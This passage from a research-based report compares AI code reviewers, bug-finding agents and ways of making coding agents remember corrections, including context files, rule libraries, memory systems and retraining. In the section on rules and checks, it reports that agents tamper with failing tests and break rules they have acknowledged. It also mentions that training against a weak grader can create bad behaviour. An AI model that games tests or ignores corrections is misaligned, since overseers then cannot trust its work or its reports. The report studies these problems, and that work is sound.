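| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
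| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models caught more wrong changes at high effort than at low, though Sonnet's improvement fell just short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus sometimes accepted changes without any reasoning, and six of those changes were wrong.

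Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect that the stronger test checked for. If every review that mentioned the defect is counted as finding it, whatever the verdict, Opus at high effort found it in 36 of the 55 wrong changes, or 65 per cent. That is close to Opus 5's rate in Yang's benchmark for bugs that people had discovered only after merging, which suggests that the two studies' results differ less than their headline figures do.

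Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. In the 32 cases where the issue may not require what the test checks, a reviewer could mention the behaviour but decide that nobody had asked for it. The issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six, but six cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. Claude models also judged what each issue required and what each review had noticed, and nobody checked those judgements by hand.

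Opus may have reviewed changes less accurately when it had seen the official fix in training. Given only the text of an issue, it could reproduce 67 per cent of the lines in the fix that the issue didn't contain, so it had probably seen many of the fixes. At medium effort, it accepted 64 per cent of the wrong changes for issues where it could reproduce the whole fix, and 27 per cent where it could reproduce only part. It may have accepted wrong changes because they resembled the fix it had memorised, but the issues where it could reproduce the whole fix may also have been harder to review.

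Shen develops a product that uses an AI reviewer in this way, and concludes that none of the nine settings is a strong gate.

### What an AI reviewer is worth

The value of a reviewer depends on how many of the changes it sees are wrong. The stronger tests reject 16.7 per cent of the Django changes that pass the original ones. Suppose 1,000 such changes arrive and Opus reviews them at medium effort:

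| | Arrive | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 833 | 48 | 785 |
| Wrong | 167 | 88 | 79 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 864 |

If *w* is the share of wrong changes that arrive, *s* the false success rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then the share of accepted changes that are wrong is

*ws* / (*ws* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)).

The share of accepted changes that are wrong is (0.167 × 0.473) / (0.167 × 0.473 + 0.833 × 0.943), or 9.1 per cent. The reviewer therefore reduces the share of wrong changes from about one in six to one in eleven. This costs about $95, or just over a dollar for each wrong change it stops. But 48 of the 136 rejected changes are correct, so somebody has to check the rejections too.

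If half of the incoming changes were wrong, a third of the accepted ones would still be wrong. An AI reviewer therefore works best after other checks have removed most of the bad changes.

These figures also depend on the disputed labels. If the 32 doubtful changes counted as correct, Opus at medium effort would have rejected 17 of 67 correct changes, a false alarm rate of 25 per cent instead of 6.

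Adding a second reviewer helps less than you might expect. Opus at medium effort stopped 29 of the 55 wrong changes, Haiku at high effort stopped 27, and the two together stopped 34. They should have stopped about 42 if their mistakes were unrelated, but they tended to miss the same changes. Repeating the same review may add even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again at high effort, it never changed its verdict.

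People disagree with one another more than that, as the maintainers' judgments of human changes that had already been merged showed. But a human reviewer may know things about the project that a model couldn't learn from its files.

### Agents find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix

AI reviewers also tend to notice different problems from the ones that matter most to maintainers. In *PROBE* (not the code-generation benchmark of the same name), Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search whole projects for bugs. They used the January 2025 versions of 20 projects and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

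The best agent found 20.8 per cent of these bugs. At most 8.1 per cent of any model's findings matched the maintainers' fixes, but most of the other findings were real bugs too. A panel of AI judges tried to reproduce a sample and confirmed about 85 per cent, and the researchers mostly agreed with the panel when they graded some of the same findings by hand. Maintainers had not fixed those bugs, perhaps because nobody had run into them.

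| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled extreme value, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for a kind of input that the program should support | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

Agents were better at finding lines that are wrong in themselves, while maintainers more often fixed omissions. Of the bugs maintainers fixed, 10.8 per cent appeared only in a particular environment, compared with 4.7 per cent for agents. The fault in the sales function is of this kind, because it appears only when a feed is dead.

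Different runs of the same agent agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers. For a typical type of bug, a run of GPT-5.6 Luna was about six times as likely to find a bug that another run had found as one that the maintainers had found. A team that relies on many AI reviewers may therefore get repeated reports of the same local mistakes and still miss the problems its users will complain about.

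### Which checks would expose the zero?

Other checks can expose faults that reviewers miss. None of the studies here compares all of them on the same code, and the evidence for some is thin. In the sales function, each would work differently:

| Check | How it could expose the zero | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test written without seeing the code | Expects 500 when two feeds are dead, but gets 400 | The tester makes the same guess and expects 400 |
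| Property-based test | Finds that adding a dead feed lowers the average | Nobody thinks of the property |
| Small change | Gives the reviewer only nine lines to question | The fault lies between two small changes |
| Written assumption | Tells the managers that "no figure" counts as no sales | The model doesn't recognise that it has assumed anything |
| Loud error | Names the missing stores the first time a feed fails | Nobody reads the message |
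| Formal proof | Can't prove that the result is the average of the stores that answered | The statement to prove contains the same guess |

The evidence is strongest for tests written separately from the code, since the stronger SWE-bench Verified tests exposed so many wrong changes. But some of those tests included unneeded details from the official fixes. A tester who works from the request alone avoids this problem, but has to fill the same gaps in the request as the programmer. In the sales example, the tester should ask the managers, not the model that wrote the function, what to report when a feed fails.

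A property-based test states something that should hold for every input, and a tool then generates inputs that might break it. Suppose the managers want the average of the stores that answered. Dead feeds should then make no difference to it. With Hypothesis, a Python tool for such tests, a programmer could write:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def fetch_sales(store):  # stand-in for the real feeds
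    if store is None:    # None means a dead feed
        raise TimeoutError
    return store

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 1000), min_size=1), st.integers(1, 5))
def test_dead_feeds(figures, dead):
    stores = figures + [None] * dead
    assert average_sales(stores) == average_sales(figures)
```

The plausible version returns 0.5 instead of 1 when given one dead feed and one store that sold a single item. The programmer had to think of dead feeds but didn't have to choose those numbers.

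Paina and colleagues compared an agent that writes property-based tests with one that mainly reads the code, using the ten Python projects in their benchmark. At medium effort, the testing agent reported 97 bugs, of which 15.5 per cent matched maintainers' fixes. The reading agent reported 1,412, of which 6.7 per cent matched. But the testing agent found only 0.9 per cent of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, against 6.1 per cent for the reading agent. Property-based tests may therefore give fewer but more relevant warnings, though the agents searched old code rather than checking new changes.

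Several results favour small changes. AI reviewers in Yang's study did worse on large pull requests, and the developers in Singh's experiment accepted more incorrect code when it was complex. In *PROBE*, agents found less than 1 per cent of the bugs when they had to search a whole project at once, and roughly ten times as many when the researchers divided the project into small groups of files. But splitting up the work can hide an inconsistency between two parts, the most common cause of agents' failures in *CrossSWE*, so somebody still has to test the parts together.

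The evidence for writing down assumptions is much weaker. Microsoft's programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that they could respond better and faster when the author gave them context, and 14 of the 32 participants in Khojah's experiment used the prompt on the label to guide their review. Neither study measured whether the extra information helped reviewers find more faults. A wrong description can mislead a reviewer, as it misled some of Yang's agents. For the sales function, though, the sentence "a store that sends no figure counts as having sold nothing" would let a manager who can't read code spot the mistake.

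The case for loud errors is based mainly on reasoning and on examples such as the beginner's crash and the original Vendetect error message. An error needn't stop the whole report. The function could average the figures from the eight stores that responded and print "2 stores sent no figure" beside the result.

A formal proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But it may prove the wrong statement, as happened in the MIP\* = RE project. If the specification for the sales function defined a missing figure as zero, the plausible version would satisfy it.

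A proof would also be excessive for nine lines of code. In a few minutes, someone could ask the managers what they want when a feed fails and write one test from their answer. That test would expose the zero before the first report went out.

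## What can mentoring correct?

A test written from the managers' answer fixes one sales function. Whether the mistake returns in the next one depends on what its author learned. A junior programmer can apply a lesson to other code and remember it for years, but a model in everyday use loses it when the session ends unless somebody writes it down. Even then, a later session may not find or follow the note. Written corrections work best for mistakes that people can describe in advance and software can check for.

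### What a junior gets from a correction

Suppose a junior programmer called Maya wrote the sales function. In review, a senior colleague explains why it is wrong to enter a zero for a dead feed.

Maya repairs the line, but she may also stop believing that missing data can count as zero. Months later, when she averages readings from temperature sensors that sometimes drop out, she may leave out the missing readings without anyone telling her. She may also learn to check with whoever will use the number when a request doesn't mention missing data. If her colleague had simply changed the line, she might have learned none of this, like the beginner who repairs one end of a loop and still believes that arrays start at 1.

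The best evidence that this kind of help works comes from software engineers at a large company. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) followed them from 2019 to 2024, through the office closures of 2020 and the return-to-office orders of 2022 and 2023. It compared teams that had shared an office with teams already spread across several sites, which these changes affected less. Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers got on their code by 18.3 per cent and improved the code's quality. Younger and newer employees gained most, but sitting together also reduced the amount of code their experienced colleagues wrote.

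In an earlier version of the study, by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), engineers who sat near their coworkers got smaller raises at first but larger ones in the long run, which suggests that they kept what they had learned. Juniors don't always seek this help, though. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, quotes the researchers as saying that junior engineers value mentorship "but find it costly to ask for it".

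Code review is one way to provide mentoring without being asked. According to *Code Review in the Classroom* (2020), Google reviews code partly to pass on knowledge. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) describes earlier studies in which code authors and reviewers learned from each other, but criticizes them for never clearly defining "learning".

These results concern feedback, quality and pay. They don't show how often a junior programmer repeats a mistake after a colleague has explained it, so they provide no human figure to compare with the agent figures below.

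### Why an agent starts again

A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so a correction affects its work only while it remains in the text the model reads, usually until the session ends.

The programmer Avdi Grimm describes at avdi.codes telling a coding agent to use the Table Data Gateway pattern, in which one object handles all access to a database table. The agent did so perfectly the first time, whereas a junior would have needed much more help. But the agent's taste and instincts never improve, however often Grimm reworks its code or explains how to rework it. Grimm therefore compares agents to film spies with amnesia, such as Jason Bourne, who have extraordinary skills but can't form new memories except "in the most superficial ways".

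That exception matters more now that teams have put a lot of work into written memory. For a written correction to prevent a mistake, somebody has to record it, a later session has to load it, and the agent has to follow it. As an invented example, if a team records 80 per cent of its corrections, later sessions load the relevant one 90 per cent of the time, and the agent then follows it 70 per cent of the time, corrections work in about half of the cases where they should (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). Even a correction that is recorded, loaded and followed helps only if it covers the new case.

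### General instructions for a project

The simplest written memory is the context file. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help agents complete real tasks in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files, and added 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

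The generated files lowered the success rate by about 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The generated files made the work at least 20 per cent more expensive, because the agents ran more tests and read more files.

The instructions did affect the agents' behavior. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a Python package manager, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average. Otherwise they almost never used it. A context file can therefore correct a habit such as using the wrong tool. The benchmark didn't measure this, because its tests checked only whether the code worked.

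*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each condition, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53 per cent of its runs without a context file and 56 per cent with one, while Codex passed 59 and 57 per cent. Letting the agents look up topics in a set of project notes didn't help either.

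Khatri then read the runs that had nearly passed, looking for a fact that the file could have supplied, but found none. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri calls this a lack of skill rather than knowledge. A mentor might help a junior with such a choice by discussing the design, but a page of project conventions doesn't address it.

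The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point improvement more than 40 per cent of the time. Agents' results also vary from run to run. When Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave a small agent the same 48 tasks twice without changing anything, nine results changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

One specific warning did seem to change how an agent worked. A project's file said that its full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, so the evidence is tentative.

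### Lessons from a particular mistake

Most context files describe a project rather than an agent's mistakes, so they are only a rough substitute for mentoring. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) came closer to mentoring by following agents after a correction. It used Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same small open model.

Each agent first wrote a program that worked but had a security fault. For example, a program that stores unlimited data from a caller lets an attacker exhaust the computer's memory. The researchers showed the agent the failing security tests, and it repaired the fault in 85.7 per cent of cases. Later it got another task in which the same type of fault was easy to introduce.

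In a new session, the agents made the mistake again 26.7 per cent of the time. Agents that had never seen the correction made it 27.5 per cent of the time, so the earlier repair had left almost no trace. The details depend on how similar the later task was. These are the rates when it came directly after the repair:

| What the agent had to go on | Variant of the corrected task | Different task, same type of fault |
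|---|---|---|
| No earlier correction | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| New session after the repair | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| Same session, with the repair still in the text | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| New session with the agent's own note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Both the conversation and the note clearly helped with variants of the corrected task. On different tasks, the conversation didn't help, and the note's apparent benefit could be due to chance. The agents mostly failed to make the kind of step Maya made from missing sales to missing temperatures.

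The agents also never saved the lesson unless somebody asked. When asked, they wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of those notes tied the lesson to particular functions or fields in the repaired program. Renor's small agent rarely wrote notes, despite instructions to do so.

A lesson can also be too general. Guo and colleagues gave the agents all 218 principles from a well-known guide to secure coding, and the mistake still appeared 24.2 per cent of the time. With only the relevant principles, the rate was 23.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers restated the relevant principle for the kind of code being written, saying where it applied and what to check, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

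Their own system, PRECEPT, automates this rewriting. It runs an agent on practice tasks, identifies which principle failed, proposes a more specific version and keeps it only if it improves results in new runs. With the resulting library of principles, the agents repeated the mistake 11.5 per cent of the time. The library also worked for agents whose failures had not been used to build it.

One rewritten principle, which told the agent to fill in templates with Python's `format` function, was too broad. That function treats double braces specially, but Codex applied the principle to web pages that used double braces for names, and greeted a user as `{Alice}`. People overgeneralise too, but a colleague can usually ask them to explain their reasoning.

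These gains came from short, self-contained tasks. In real projects, PRECEPT made no measurable difference, and about 13 per cent of the agent's working code was secure with or without it. Avoiding roughly half of the failures the researchers examined required knowing how that project enforced security. The tasks were also much longer, with a median of 108 tool calls instead of 9, and in a third of those failures the agent never opened the principles.

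### Finding the lesson again

A team with hundreds of saved lessons can't show the agent all of them, so it needs a memory system to choose among them. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests such systems on 111 tasks from 90 projects. For every task, the project's history contained a lesson that had already helped one model, so the researchers knew there was something useful to find.

They first gave that lesson directly to five other models. Four solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more of the tasks, gains small enough to be chance, and the fifth solved the same number. They then tested four memory systems, which had to build their own records from the history and pick one for each of three models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did no better than without memory.

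In 69 per cent of the 231 cases the researchers studied where a memory had made the results worse, relevant history had reached the model, but the record had lost the useful part or buried it in a long transcript. The systems seldom failed because they picked an unrelated record. For one task, the model received a 334-line record of a different problem in the same project, while the verified lesson for the task was five lines long. The model solved the task in all four attempts without the record and failed all four with it.

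Deleting random lines from these long records helped about as much as deleting the misleading ones, so much of the harm came from length alone. A short lesson written by someone who understood the mistake may therefore help more than a complete archive of sessions. The benchmark didn't include any Claude or GPT models, which might handle long records better.

### From rules to checks

Even an agent that has been given the right rule may break it. Grimm complains that agents tamper with failing tests after being explicitly told not to. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disobedience using about two months of one person's real history with coding agents. They collected 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up after itself, and gave the tasks to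 six models.

| What the agent received | Checks it satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections chosen by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the result | 70.1% |

Written rules helped a good deal, but the agents still broke almost half of them. Sometimes an agent acknowledged a correction, or repeated the rule in its plan, and then didn't follow it. Checking the work helped in these cases, but choosing the relevant rules did not.

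Zhou and colleagues built a system, also called TellOnce, that turns a user's corrections into such checks. Suppose a user says, "Clean up temporary files before finishing." The system first decides whether this is a lasting rule or applies only to the current task, and whether it covers every project. It then writes a check, which can be a short program if the rule is simple. If the rule needs judgement, another model does the checking. The system tests each check on invented examples that follow or break the rule before using it. If the agent later breaks the rule, the system can block the action or send the work back.

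On one benchmark in a larger experiment with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one rule in 55.5 per cent of its responses when it was given the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2 per cent with the full system. Its task scores hardly changed. Most of these rules concerned how users like their work done, so the results are better evidence about following conventions than about avoiding wrong answers.

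### A team that saw no repeats

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026), a report from Microsoft, is much more encouraging. It describes a team that responded to review comments almost as a good junior would. Whenever the team accepted a comment that pointed to a general type of mistake, someone added a rule to a shared instruction file. The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks. The agent also had to go through a checklist before submitting code.

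The team tracked nine types of error after adding rules against them, and none came back. Aggarwal and Ghalaty count 74 "session-exposures" without a repeat, but there were only 11 sessions. They reached 74 by counting each later session once for every rule already in force, so a rule added in the first session contributes ten.

Many of those sessions may have given the agent no chance to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 were mainly for writing code. The others were for work such as reviewing colleagues' changes and investigating failures in production. If all 74 had been real and independent opportunities, zero repeats would make a true rate above 4 per cent unlikely. If only 18 were, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15 per cent.

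Aggarwal and Ghalaty had no comparison group, so nobody knows how often the errors would have returned without the rules. In Guo's experiment, agents that had received no correction made the mistake in only about a quarter of their attempts, even though the tasks were chosen to elicit it. Aggarwal and Ghalaty were also evaluating their own method in a single organisation. They present the result as an observation and don't claim to have proved the cause.

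The result is still believable for the errors they tracked, which were narrow and easy to name. One rule forbade a certain way of building log messages, and another covered a faulty condition that was always true. Precise rules like these worked better than broad ones, as they did in Guo's experiment. The team also found that rules can conflict, a problem that grows with the file. One rule required closing every resource of a certain kind after use, but a later one forbade closing a particular resource of that kind. A reviewer noticed the conflict, and the team narrowed the first rule.

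### Which mistakes a written correction can prevent

Taken together, these studies suggest a rough order, from the mistakes that are easiest to correct in writing to the hardest:

| Mistake | Example | What a written correction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a convention | Installing packages with the wrong tool | A line in the context file often works, and a check makes it more reliable |
| Repeating an error with a recognisable form | Storing unlimited data from a caller | A rule for that kind of code helps, especially with a check |
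| Not knowing a fact about the project | Treating a dead feed as a store with no sales | A note can supply the fact once somebody has noticed the gap |
| Choosing a poor design | Waiting for a login to fail instead of renewing it | Context files have shown no measurable benefit |
| Making an assumption that nobody foresaw | Whatever the next request leaves out | There is no rule to write yet |

Once somebody finds the zero in the sales function, it can move up this table. The team could write "never replace a missing figure with a number" and have software reject any code that catches an error and then adds a constant to a list. This would stop `sales.append(0)` but not `sales.append(last_week)`, which is also a guess because it fills the gap with an old figure. A person who had understood the first correction would probably question the second line.

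The closest test gives little reason to expect that a general instruction such as "check your assumptions" would cover the unforeseen cases. When Guo and colleagues added a one-line reminder to write secure code, the rate of repeated mistakes fell only from 27.5 to 25.3 per cent, which may be chance. A junior can learn which kinds of gap tend to cause trouble in a particular company, and whom to ask about them. An agent can follow an instruction to ask about missing data, but somebody must first realise that the instruction is needed.

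### Correction by retraining

A model's developer can also change its weights through further training and release the result as a new version, so every copy of that version has the change. To get the same effect, a mentor would have to teach every junior programmer separately.

Further training can correct mistakes that no rule describes. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, Kimi K2.7 Code solved tasks after further training that it had previously failed. Some of those failures had come from unchecked assumptions, and nobody had to write a note about each assumption to correct them.

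But retraining suits common mistakes better than local ones. A model developer could teach its models to treat missing data more carefully, but is unlikely to train them on when one chain's stores are open. Teams that use a commercial model usually can't change its weights, so they still need written notes while they wait for a new version.

Retraining is also harder to inspect and undo. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their work, distinguishes lessons kept in notes and tools, in the program that runs the model, and in the model's weights. Changes later in that list can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. A team can delete a bad rule from a context file in seconds, but bad behavior trained into the weights reaches everyone who uses the model. Wen's experiment showed how training against a weak grader can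 create such behavior. The survey therefore recommends comparing the old and new versions on tasks not used in the update, and reporting what got worse as well as what improved.
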